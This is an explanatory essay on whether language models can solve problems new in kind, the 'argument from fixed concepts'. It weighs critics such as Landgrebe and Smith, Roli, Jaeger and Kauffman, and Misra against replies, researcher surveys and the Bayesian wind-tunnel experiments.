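# Can language models solve problems unlike anything in their training? The argument from fixed concepts

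## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The best models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Some AI researchers think that developing these models further in the same way will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

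One group of critics thinks language models will not be able to solve problems unlike anything in their training, however well they score on tests. They argue that training leaves a model with a fixed stock of concepts, and that every agent eventually meets a new kind of situation and has to cope with it on the first attempt. If that requires a concept the model lacks, the model will be stuck where a person might not be. Many of these critics add that new concepts come only from living in the world, as animals do and robots perhaps could. Defenders answer that models learn from the material they are given with a problem, use tools, and have solved problems that people designed to be new.

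The worry predates computers. Descartes accepted that a machine might utter words, but he thought it could never arrange them into a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Millière and Buckner (2026) open *The Philosophy of Language Models* with this passage and remark that language models now appear to challenge Descartes's claim. Because these models can answer unrehearsed questions fluently, critics have had to say more exactly which kind of novelty they mean.

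### What training fixes and what a model computes afresh

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A neural network does arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights.

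Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The layers then revise each vector using the other tokens available. For example, if the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", a good continuation is "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. Attention is the part of the network that carries the information that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase.

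Attention works as follows. From each token's vector the network computes three more, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at "cabinet" with the key of every token up to that point, which yields a relevance score for each, and then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, d is the number of entries in each of these vectors, and the sum runs over all the tokens in view. The network mixes the values in these proportions and adds the mixture to the vector at "cabinet". If training has gone well, much of the mixture comes from the token "keys". Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, and the network uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

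Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. It starts from random weights and often uses trillions of words of text. The network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Each adjustment is meant to reduce a penalty, −log P(token_i | token_1, …, token_i−1). The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.

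Training adjusts a model's weights, and the adjustments stop when training ends. Everyone who uses a given release normally gets the same weights, and conversations don't change them. The activations, which are the queries, keys, proportions and revised vectors that the network computes from a particular text, change with every input. For example, the network always uses the same rule to turn a vector into a query, but the resulting queries depend on the input. A model with frozen weights can therefore enter internal states that it never entered in training. It can also get better at a task from examples in its context (the text and other input in its view), which researchers call in-context learning. Much of the dispute is about whether any of this amounts to a new concept.

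"Text-trained" only partly describes current systems. After pre-training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The model then learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from other people's writing. Many models also take in images. The software around a model, called its harness, can run parts of the output as commands and add the results to the context, which lets the model search the web or execute code. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of recent progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more computation per question, and the scaffolding that turns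 models into agents. An argument about text alone covers only pre-training well.

In a bad version of their argument, critics claim that language models cannot reason or understand because they only predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. It overlooks the later stages of training and mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. The same reasoning would imply that humans only reproduce, because evolution selects for offspring. The argument from fixed concepts can be made without this fallacy, but it requires some other reason to believe that the concepts are fixed.

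### Concepts and situations

The argument also needs an account of what a concept is. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors offered a geometrical one. Its quality dimensions are the ways things can differ for a given creature, such as hue, brightness, temperature, weight and pitch. Dimensions that belong together, like the three dimensions of colour, form a domain. An object is a point in the space, and the closer two points are, the more alike the objects are. A natural property is a convex region of a domain, which means that if two shades both count as red, every shade between them does too. In symbols, if x and y lie in the region, so does tx + (1 − t)y for every t from 0 to 1. A richer concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains (colour, shape, taste) and weights them differently. Convex regions result if people remember a typical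 case for each category and assign every new object to the category whose typical case is nearest.

On this picture, there are two ways to gain a concept. Someone who already sees colours can learn "teal" from a few samples by marking off a new region in a space she already has. A child who judges the amount of water by its height in the glass has a harder task, because she must learn to treat volume as a dimension separate from height. Physicists did something similar when they separated mass from weight. Critics who say that a model has a fixed stock of concepts need to show that it can't gain concepts in the second way, since nobody doubts that a model can learn a new label for a combination of familiar features. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes a similar claim about language models in his own geometrical terms. Gärdenfors's theory fits transformers only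 loosely, because the theory's dimensions are few and meaningful, while a transformer's vectors have thousands of coordinates, most of which have no obvious meaning individually.

The term "situated" also needs care. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). A chapter led by the computer scientist Alan Mackworth distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse: embodiment, which means having a physical body, and situatedness, which means having a place in a particular environment, possibly with other agents in it. Here, an agent is situated if it senses its environment, acts on it and is affected by it in turn. A share-trading program arguably meets this definition without a body, and so does a thermostat, though only minimally. Critics who demand situatedness usually want much more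 than a thermostat has, and they need to specify how much more.

### Four grades of novelty

People who argue about whether models can handle "new" problems often mean different things by "new". A chess player, for example, can face at least four degrees of novelty.

1. An unseen position. The rules and the starting array are the usual ones, but nobody has reached this arrangement of pieces before. That is an everyday event, since chess allows something like 10^44 positions.
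2. A changed starting array. In Chess960, a variant that Bobby Fischer promoted, a draw puts the pieces on the back rank into one of 960 arrangements. The openings that the player memorised are mostly useless, while the rules and many general principles carry over.
3. A game whose rules the player must discover. The pieces are unfamiliar, nobody explains them, and the player has to find out by trying which moves the game allows and what counts as winning.
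4. A situation in which treating it as a game is the mistake. The opponent's face droops and his speech begins to slur. A player who goes on searching for the best reply has misread what is happening.

Defenders who say that models cope with novelty usually mean unseen positions or changed arrays, and increasingly games with unknown rules. Millière and Buckner answer the charge of parroting by pointing out that language models produce outputs that are absent from their training text, but that is only grade 1 novelty. They are unimpressed by plausible chess moves from a model whose training text contained thousands of game transcripts.

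They also describe a more careful sceptic, who borrows the statistical distinction between interpolation, which is prediction in regions that the training examples cover well, and extrapolation, which is prediction where they give little or no support. This sceptic says that models interpolate but are unreliable when they extrapolate, and cites cases in which a superficial change in the wording of a task makes performance collapse. On this view, models can become unreliable as early as the changed array.

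The philosophical critics usually mean grade 4, and sometimes grade 3. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave Scienceline (2026) a real example that comes close to grade 4. An AI system encountered a highway billboard showing a police officer holding up a stop sign. It had seen nothing similar in training and struggled to interpret the image, whereas people know that a stop sign pictured in an advertisement is not an order to stop.

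The four grades do not rank problems by difficulty. Almost anyone would see that the opponent needs a doctor, while many people would make no progress in the unfamiliar game. A problem can also be new in kind without having to be solved on the first attempt. In the game with unknown rules, the player may try things out, and those trials are part of the first encounter. Other problems allow no trials because a single mistake rules out another attempt.

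### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the argument runs:

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to solve one-shot novel problems, that is, problems new in kind to it, at the first encounter and without practice on others like them.
2. Some of these problems call for a concept that the solver does not yet have.
3. Pre-training fixes a language model's concepts, and nothing that happens while people use the model adds to them.
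4. New concepts come only from situated engagement with the world, which a model trained on text lacks.
5. So such a model cannot be generally intelligent.

This argument is a composite, and few critics defend all of it. It contains two arguments, since steps 1 and 2 lead to the conclusion with either step 3 or step 4. Step 3 is enough without step 4 because, if the concepts cannot grow, it does not matter where new ones would come from. A defender who shows that a model forms a new concept while it reads a prompt has therefore answered only step 3. The critic can still use step 4 to argue that the model merely reassembled what people with bodies and lives had already written down. Connecting a model to a laboratory gives the defender a reply to step 4, but step 3 still needs an answer if the weights stay frozen.

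Whether step 1 is true depends on what "general intelligence" means, and people define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, defines AGI mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A system might meet that standard and still be unable to handle the rare case that resembles nothing before it. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman considers himself "70 to 80% there" and has in mind almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang thinks AGI has already arrived, but his test was an agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Critics who accept step 1 are using the term in a stricter sense, which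 is fair if they apply it to people too. People often fail at new kinds of problems, so the standard should be some rate of success rather than a perfect record. Sarma and colleagues also note that substantial disagreement remains even when definitions and information are held constant.

It is easy to accept step 2 too quickly. The chess player whose opponent falls ill already has the concept of a stroke, and a driver who passes the billboard already has the concept of an advertisement. They need to see that the familiar concept applies, which is hard for machines but is a different problem from lacking the concept. If most grade 4 cases are like this, a fixed stock of concepts would matter less than critics suppose, provided the stock is large. The clearest cases of a missing concept come from science, where, for example, somebody had to be the first to distinguish mass from weight.

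Step 3 infers that a model's concepts stay unchanged during use because its weights do. The weights of most deployed models do stay unchanged during use, but the inference holds only if concepts reside in the weights alone and never in the activations. Some developers would rather build models whose weights change during use than dispute the inference. Millière told Scienceline that some people are betting on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience without forgetting what came before.

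Step 4 has respectable but incomplete support. In a chapter for AAAI, Mackworth writes that an agent in the real world needs common sense that "can only come from interaction", and that text leaves out the mundane knowledge everyone takes for granted. But he also writes that embodiment is sufficient, though "not strictly necessary", for learning and testing models of cause and effect. If an agent can learn causes without a body, a critic needs a further reason why it could not learn concepts without one.

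### Three strengths of the claim

"Language models cannot be generally intelligent" can mean three things, and the evidence that bears on them differs.

The in-principle claim, which the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith defend in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), is that no algorithm of any kind can be generally intelligent. If they are right, neither a chatbot nor a computer-run robot with a lifetime of experience could be generally intelligent. Many who stress the body's role in intelligence do not go this far. Mackworth's chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle to embodied machines reaching or exceeding human-level performance.

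The architectural claim is that no text-trained transformer with unchanging weights can be generally intelligent, though some other machine might be. Its best-known proponent is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the field will not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", which means making models bigger and training them on more data with more computing power. LeCun argues more broadly that the field needs systems of a different design, which learn to predict how the world behaves. The quote alone is weaker than this, because "just" leaves open the possibility that an improved language model could reach human level.

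The practical claim is that current training methods leave models too poor at new problems, though nothing in principle stops them from doing better. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, comes close to making this claim. He describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, quotes him and separates doubters who blame the structure of language models from those who blame the way developers train them. According to the article, though, there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

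People constantly shift between these claims, often from a weaker one to a stronger one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that AGI will require new architectures. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he notes that OpenAI's chief executive expects someone to find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor, and he treats this as a concession. But someone can expect a better architecture without thinking the current one is incapable. Similarly, a model's failure on a puzzle is direct evidence for the practical claim, but it counts as evidence for either of the other two only with substantial further support.

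### What AI researchers think

The figure critics cite most often comes from the survey in the March 2025 AAAI report. Of the 475 respondents, 76% rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Fortune presented the result as showing that most academics in the field agree with LeCun.

The 76% majority comes from a mostly academic sample. About a fifth of the respondents were students, and 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, compared with 19% in corporate research. Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, so the 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 answers. The question was about all current approaches, not language models in particular. Answering "unlikely" doesn't by itself commit a person to any of the numbered steps, since she could think the money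 will run out, expect another invention to be added to the transformer, or agree with Landgrebe and Smith.

Other parts of the survey come closer to them. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and logic. That view leans towards the architectural claim. Of the roughly 150 people who answered on embodiment, 75% agreed that it is important for the future of AI research, which is a much weaker claim than step 4. According to The Decoder's summary, the panel said that current systems cannot learn continuously, lack a structured memory for episodes, and have gaps in causal reasoning and real-world interaction. These complaints are close to those in steps 3 and 4, but the panel presented them as shortcomings of current systems, not as impossibilities.

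The survey is also old for this field. In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, though they did better than the general public and forecasters with strong records. Experts can underestimate the pace of progress and still be right about where it leads, but the survey's respondents judged "current approaches" in early 2025, before much of that progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers, which drew attention for its answers to a different question. More than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

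Expert opinion on scaling remains unsettled in 2026. Stanford's long-running study of AI concluded in November that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a milder assessment. It says that parts of the approach seem to be nearing their limits, but that scaling by a few more orders of magnitude looks feasible in principle. It leaves open whether enough gains in quantity bring a leap in quality.

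## Why do some philosophers and biologists say that only a living agent can cope with new situations?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI long before language models existed. The programs of his day drew logical conclusions from stored facts and rules, and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that people mostly don't think that way. One difficulty with such programs is the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969. Suppose a robot moves a kettle from the stove to the table. The water in the kettle moves too, but the walls stay the same colour. A program that relies on logic can't conclude this from the move alone. In the simplest scheme, programmers write a separate statement for each pair of an action and a fact it leaves unchanged, so 100 actions and 1,000 facts can require nearly 100,000 statements.

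Logicians later found shorter ways to write all this down, but philosophers had meanwhile given the name to the broader question of how a system can tell what is relevant without checking everything it knows. The heat of the kettle, for example, matters if a toddler is standing by the table. Checking every stored fact takes too long, and a rule about which facts to check first would depend on knowing what is relevant. Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger, thought that people avoid the problem because their bodies, skills and concerns make some things stand out before they start to reason. His criticism applies less directly to language models. A transformer has no hand-written rules to search through, and it uses weights learned in training to calculate a relevance score for every token in its context. Later critics therefore needed arguments that also apply to systems that learn.

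### Brains as systems that nobody can model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) agree with Dreyfus, but for mathematical reasons instead of his Heideggerian ones. They claim that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person.

Landgrebe and Smith take their idea of intelligence from the German philosopher Max Scheler, who wrote about it in the 1920s. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, a reply to Harris's warnings about superintelligent machines, they say that an animal behaves intelligently when it suddenly does something that suits a new situation and serves its goals, without having learned the action through training or trial and error. This is almost the same as solving a one-shot novel problem, so anyone who accepts the definition has already accepted step 1 of the argument from fixed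 concepts.

Under this strict definition, someone who works out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trying moves is not acting intelligently. Arguably, neither is a chess player who recognises that her opponent is having a stroke because she once read about the symptoms. A critic who uses the definition against machines has to apply it just as strictly to people.

The book's main argument has five premises. Some are definitions, and others are claims about the world that could turn out to be false.

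| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people | Definition of AGI |
| A2 | The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software | Empirical claim about engineering |
| B1 | An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour | Partly a definition of emulation, partly empirical |
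| B2 | Nobody can build such a model of a complex system | Mathematical claim, without a formal proof |
| B3 | The human brain and nervous system form a complex system | Empirical, given a definition of "complex" |
| C | AGI is impossible | Conclusion |

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. They contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, such as a toaster or the solar system, whose behaviour people can predict from known laws. They give complex systems seven properties, including a supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down, and chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later. *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) relies on three properties: complex systems have a variable phase space, are not ergodic and depend on their context.

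A system's phase space has a dimension for each quantity that describes the system's parts. A steam engine keeps the same phase space throughout its working life. A child who learns to swim gains a new way in which her behaviour can vary, and an older model of her has no dimension for it. In an ergodic system, such as a gas in a sealed container, the share of time that a part spends in any region A of the phase space approaches that region's share of the volume:

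time in A / total time → volume of A / total volume

This makes long-run averages predictable. Children in a playground are not regular in this way, because their groups and games can break up at any moment for many reasons. Complex systems also behave differently in different surroundings, as many animals do when they change habitat.

It's less clear that these properties rule out a useful model. A planet on a stable orbit never visits most of the states that its energy would allow, so its motion is not ergodic, yet astronomers can predict its position centuries ahead. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why the combination of all the properties rules out every approximation that would be good enough.

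Applied to machine learning, their argument is that a network learns from examples, and no collection of examples is representative if the process that produces them keeps changing. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith concluded that machines cannot learn to hold real conversations. They noted that after more than fifty years chatbots still could not smoothly book a room or a flight, and they called an agent with spontaneous, humanlike responses over a longer period unreachable. ChatGPT came out a year later, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to systems like it. This doesn't strictly refute them, because they predicted only that a model would fail in some conversation before long, and in a way that people don't. Chatbots do still make mistakes that no person would make. But models trained on unrepresentative samples evidently converse much better than the argument's proponents expected.

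Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer can capture the regularly repeating patterns in a complex system's behaviour, which is how they explain the success of machine translation. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT should answer well only when a prompt fits patterns in its training material. This claim is much more modest than "AGI is impossible". Whether the limit is severe depends on how wide a range of prompts the patterns in trillions of words cover, which we cannot determine from any definition of complexity.

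### Replies to Landgrebe and Smith

Language models are an awkward case for premise A2, because nobody made them by modelling a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reject other routes to AGI elsewhere in the book, so their argument against language models depends heavily on those rejections. Premise B1 has a similar problem. Their 2021 paper treats a trained neural network as an algorithm like any other, and hence as a mathematical model. But training produces that model automatically, without engineers needing to know in advance how the finished network will answer a question. The lack of a mathematical theory of intelligence therefore does not show that training cannot produce an intelligent system.

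Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects mainly to B2. The argument needs the claim that no mathematics could ever model complex systems, but he finds support only for the weaker claim that no known mathematics can. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. They say that getting around the problem would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that Feynman and Heisenberg thought it impossible. Rapaport answers that well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, whereas the case against AGI rests on the authority of two physicists and on how hard the problem looks now. People could have said much the same about calculus before Newton and Leibniz.

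In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that applies H to D's own code, runs forever if H's output is "stops", and stops if H's output is "runs forever". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith's book cites this result as an example of mathematical impossibility but contains no comparable proof about complex systems. In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith allowed that suitable methods might appear one day if mathematics and physics were fundamentally transformed, but in the book they use "not possible" to mean "not ever".

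Rapaport also doubts that AGI requires emulation. He uses "simulating" a system to mean getting the same outputs from the same inputs, and "emulating" it to mean reproducing the steps in between as well. Human abilities vary, and a machine would only have to fall within their range. He thinks driverless cars need only have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Every model leaves things out, including the models in people's heads, and he suggests that an agent that tried to take in everything would be unable to act.

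This reply only partly addresses the argument. Rapaport takes his opponents to demand perfect models, but Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, describes their standard as predictions accurate enough for the task at hand. A fairer question is whether people manage any tasks for which good enough approximations are unattainable.

Simon suspects that the word "cope" shifts meaning in the claim that people cope with complex systems. Individuals hardly cope with hurricanes or stock-market crashes, and their best tools against hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If muddling through with flawed models counts as coping, machines can cope too, and if it doesn't, people can't cope either. His other main objection is that a machine could have human-level intelligence without accurately copying any particular person's brain, just as meteorologists can model how hurricanes typically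 behave without being able to predict to the minute where a particular one will make landfall. Simon admits that the possibility of such a machine still has to be shown, and that human complexity may contribute to human intelligence in ways that nobody yet understands.

Simon also questions whether computers are limited to logic systems. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and the resulting patterns arguably have all seven properties of a complex system if assessed within the simulated world. Neural networks show several of these properties during training, and some even in use. Landgrebe and Smith list independence from context as a property of logic systems, but Simon notes that attention is designed to let a model handle context. Landgrebe and Smith could correctly answer that attention is a fixed procedure, but that helps their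 case only if a fixed procedure is what stops a model from coping, which is the point in dispute.

### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the theoretical biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman start from objects rather than brains. Their central term is "affordance", the psychologist James Gibson's word for what the surroundings offer a particular agent, for good or ill. For example, a step allows climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. They think a general intelligence must be able to find and exploit new affordances, as people do when they stop a ceiling leak with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.

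Roli and colleagues give the example of an engine block. Its designers meant it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor or as a paperweight. Its cylinders can hold bottles of wine, and one of its corners can crack a coconut. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can list all such uses in advance, because the number is indefinite, though not necessarily infinite. They also claim that one use does not follow from another. For example, an object can be heavy enough to hold down paper without having the hard corner needed to crack a coconut.

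Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm operates on what they call an ontology, a set of objects, properties and relations that someone has defined beforehand. It can combine these in an enormous number of ways, as a child can combine Lego bricks, but anything it produces was already implicit in them. If the child also gets a cutter and some sticky tape, the shapes of the bricks no longer determine what she can build. The real world is like this, they argue, so no ontology can include every use of an object, and no algorithm can discover the uses that its ontology omits. Because organisms do discover new uses, Roli and colleagues conclude that organisms are not Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and that AI research cannot reach AGI with algorithms.

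This version of the in-principle claim extends step 3 from language models to every computer program. Its proponents say that a robot body doesn't help, because an algorithm still controls the robot. They leave open the possibility of machines made from living cells.

### From "cannot be listed" to "cannot be found"

The argument is weakest where it infers the limits of algorithms from the absence of a list, because a procedure can generate items that nobody has listed. For example, a very short program can print every string of up to 200 letters and spaces. One of these roughly 10^286 strings is "hit the coconut against a corner of the engine block". Given enough time, the program would print every use of an engine block that anyone could describe in 200 characters, including uses that nobody has thought of yet. It would be useless in practice because it has no way to separate good ideas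 from gibberish, and a longer list would not help with that.

Turing's result implies that no program can list all the programs that never stop. Roli and colleagues would have a much better case if they could prove that the same is true of the uses of objects, but they argue from examples. Even then, an algorithm might find some of the uses, just as a simple program can correctly identify some of the programs that never stop. People don't find every use of a screwdriver either, so an algorithm that equalled them would only have to find a reasonable number of new uses, reasonably often.

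Roli and colleagues themselves describe how an algorithm could discover that an engine block can be used to crack open coconuts. It would need to know that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. This is ordinary knowledge with thousands of other applications, and an algorithm with enough of it could find many uses that its programmers never foresaw. Roli and colleagues would say these uses don't count as new because they were already implicit in the ontology. But a person who first cracks a coconut on an engine block normally also knows about corners and shells beforehand, so by that standard her discovery isn't new either.

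They also claim that all algorithms operate deductively. That is true in the sense that, leaving aside random draws, each state of a running program follows from the state before it. But this doesn't limit the program to deductive conclusions about the world. A program that estimates house prices from past sales is deterministic, yet some of its predictions about houses outside its data are wrong, which couldn't happen if it were deducing them from true premises.

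Roli and colleagues consider the objection that a neural network could add new symbols to its ontology when it discovers new correlations. They reply that designers still choose the variables in the data and the measure of success, so the ontology is implicit in those choices. Designers of a language model do choose its tokens and the penalty for bad predictions, but they do not choose the features that the network computes between its input and its output, and they often cannot tell what those features represent. Human eyes also send signals to the brain in a fixed format, yet people can acquire new concepts. A fixed input format and a fixed training goal may restrict what a network can learn, but this has to be shown for each network.

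### Goals and staying alive

Roli and colleagues could grant most of this and answer that the real problem is selection. To pick out a good idea, a system needs some sense of what counts as good, and they hold that nothing matters to an algorithm. They describe a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block to use. Moving at random, it bumps into the block and registers that it is hard and sharp. They ask how the robot could tell that this will be useful but that being able to push the block to the left will not. It may have to combine several such discoveries before it cracks the first nut, and until then it has no rising score to show that it is getting closer.

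This is a serious difficulty for a robot that starts with no knowledge. If a solution takes ten steps and each step offers 100 options, there are 100^10, or 10^20, sequences to try. Prior knowledge drastically reduces that number, for animals as well as machines. A robot that had learned from other cases that shells break against hard edges would not have to search blindly. The robot in this example already has a goal, because the authors gave it one, but it doesn't know enough about how to reach it.

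Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that real goals require life. A cell makes its own parts. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, some of these form the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemistry inside within the limits that proteins need to fold into the enzymes that run the metabolism. If this cycle breaks down, the cell dies, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep going. An algorithm gets its goals from people, and its owners can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. Jaeger adds that computer designers deliberately separate software from hardware, whereas a cell's genetic code and its machinery continually produce each other.

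He also contrasts small worlds with large ones. In a small world, every problem has a definite starting point, target and set of possible moves. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and where they must work out what the problem is before they can solve it. This leads Jaeger back to the frame problem. An agent can't search for a solution until it has decided what is relevant, but deciding what is relevant is itself a search that also needs limits, and so on without end. He thinks organisms escape this regress because their needs determine what is relevant to them. Even a bacterium has evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison.

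The bacterium makes it harder to see why a machine could not do the same. Natural selection built in its tendency to swim towards sugar, and this ends the regress because the bacterium doesn't have to decide anything first. Training also builds responses into a network, including responses to what is relevant in a text. Jaeger sees a difference in that the bacterium's goal serves its own survival, while the network's goal comes from outside. That may well be a reason to deny that anything matters to the network, but it doesn't show that the network can't find new means to an end. A kitchen hand who opens coconuts only because the chef told him to can still notice that he could use the engine block in the yard to crack them.

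The idea of a small world also confuses the format of a problem with the problem itself. If someone types "my landlord is being strange about the deposit, what should I do?", the model receives a definite sequence of tokens, but the problem is ill-defined. The user hasn't said what the landlord did or what outcome she wants, so a good answer has to begin with questions about both. Jaeger is right that the model has access to the world only through an interface that people made, but it doesn't follow that every problem arriving through that interface is well defined.

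Jaeger accepts that computers can simulate processes that produce and maintain themselves, and says that researchers have known this for decades. He relies instead on mathematical arguments, which go back to the biologist Robert Rosen, that any simulation of a living system must remain incomplete. This argument has the same gap that Rapaport found in Landgrebe and Smith's, because an incomplete simulation is a problem only if it leaves out whatever enables organisms to deal with new situations. Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's proof that any given system of axioms leaves some true statements of arithmetic unprovable. They note that such statements very rarely come up in practice. If the behaviour that algorithms can't capture is just as rare, an algorithm could handle nearly every new situation that people can handle.

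They also consider the objection that nobody could ever tell a real agent from a sufficiently good imitation by observation, and they grant that, if so, their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their theory also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves, which is hard to explain in terms of inputs and outputs. This is a good reason to take the theory seriously as biology, but we learn less from it about what a machine could do without being alive.

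The claim that only a living agent can cope with new situations is most plausible when nobody has set a task. Because she cares about other people, a chess player notices when illness makes her opponent's face droop, although no rule of chess tells her to watch it. A program whose only goal is to win has no reason to respond to a drooping face, even if it can recognise one. Developers can give a system wider concerns, and training on human rankings of answers already does this to some extent. Researchers can test agents and robots to find out whether trained concerns make them notice things nobody asked them to look for. Neither Roli and colleagues nor Jaeger has shown that they cannot.

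## Does a fixed space of concepts limit what a system can think?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman claim that no algorithm can get beyond the objects and properties it starts with. Vishal Misra makes the narrower claim that language models learn a space of beliefs from their training text and move around in it skilfully, but cannot make a new space. If he is right, step 3 of the argument is true of today's models, though it might not be true of a machine with a different design.

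Misra calls this space a "Bayesian manifold". A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly with many dimensions, and "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Roughly, each point on the surface is a possible state of belief for the model, and reading a prompt moves the model from one point to another. *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, quotes him as saying that "these models navigate, they do not create", whereas AGI "will create new manifolds". He thinks creating new manifolds will take an advance in architecture.

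Misra's main example is relativity. In *Language models*, Misra (2025) writes that a model trained on physics from before 1915 would never derive Einstein's theory, even with unlimited computing power, because it could not "reject absolute time and propose spacetime". But Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski introduced spacetime in 1908, so the model's training data would have included both ideas. Einstein's 1915 theory was general relativity, in which matter curves spacetime. An earlier cutoff would fix the example, and researchers have begun to train models on old texts. Misra's claim that such a model would *never* derive the theory still needs an argument. He points to his group's experiments, which he thinks reveal the boundary between interpolation and discovery.

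### What the wind tunnel experiments measured

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built "Bayesian wind tunnels" for neural networks. These are tasks that test a network under controlled conditions, as a wind tunnel tests an aircraft design. The researchers can calculate the right probabilities exactly, but the tasks have too many possible cases for a network to memorise.

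In one task, a random code assigns each of 20 symbols its own output. The network sees some of the symbol-output pairs and has to predict the output for another symbol. After 16 pairs, four outputs are left, and Bayes' rule gives each a probability of one quarter. The entropy of this forecast, a measure of its uncertainty, is log2(4) = 2 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such codes, and the researchers drew a new one for every sequence, so the network had to learn to rule out used outputs rather than memorize the codes.

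Researchers trained a transformer with 2.67 million weights, tiny by current standards, and compared the entropy of its forecasts with the exact entropy at each position. Over 2,000 new codes, the average error was 0.003 bits. A simpler network of about the same size, without attention or memory, was off by 1.85 bits. Another small transformer learned to follow a random process with five hidden states. After training on 20-step sequences, it was off by less than 0.0001 bits at 20 steps and by 0.029 bits at 50 steps.

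This is good evidence that a transformer can apply Bayes' rule to the data in its context, but it hardly bears on Misra's larger claim. The researchers prove that the Bayesian forecast gets the lowest average penalty in training. They tested the networks only on the types of task they had trained them on, so the tests could not show what happens when a network needs a hypothesis from outside the training family. Agarwal and colleagues say that their results cover "filtering and elimination, not general Bayesian model selection", and they leave open whether large language models work the same way. The manifold they measured is a curve in the network's internal vectors that orders states by how uncertain the forecast is, which is much more modest than the map of concepts in Misra's argument.

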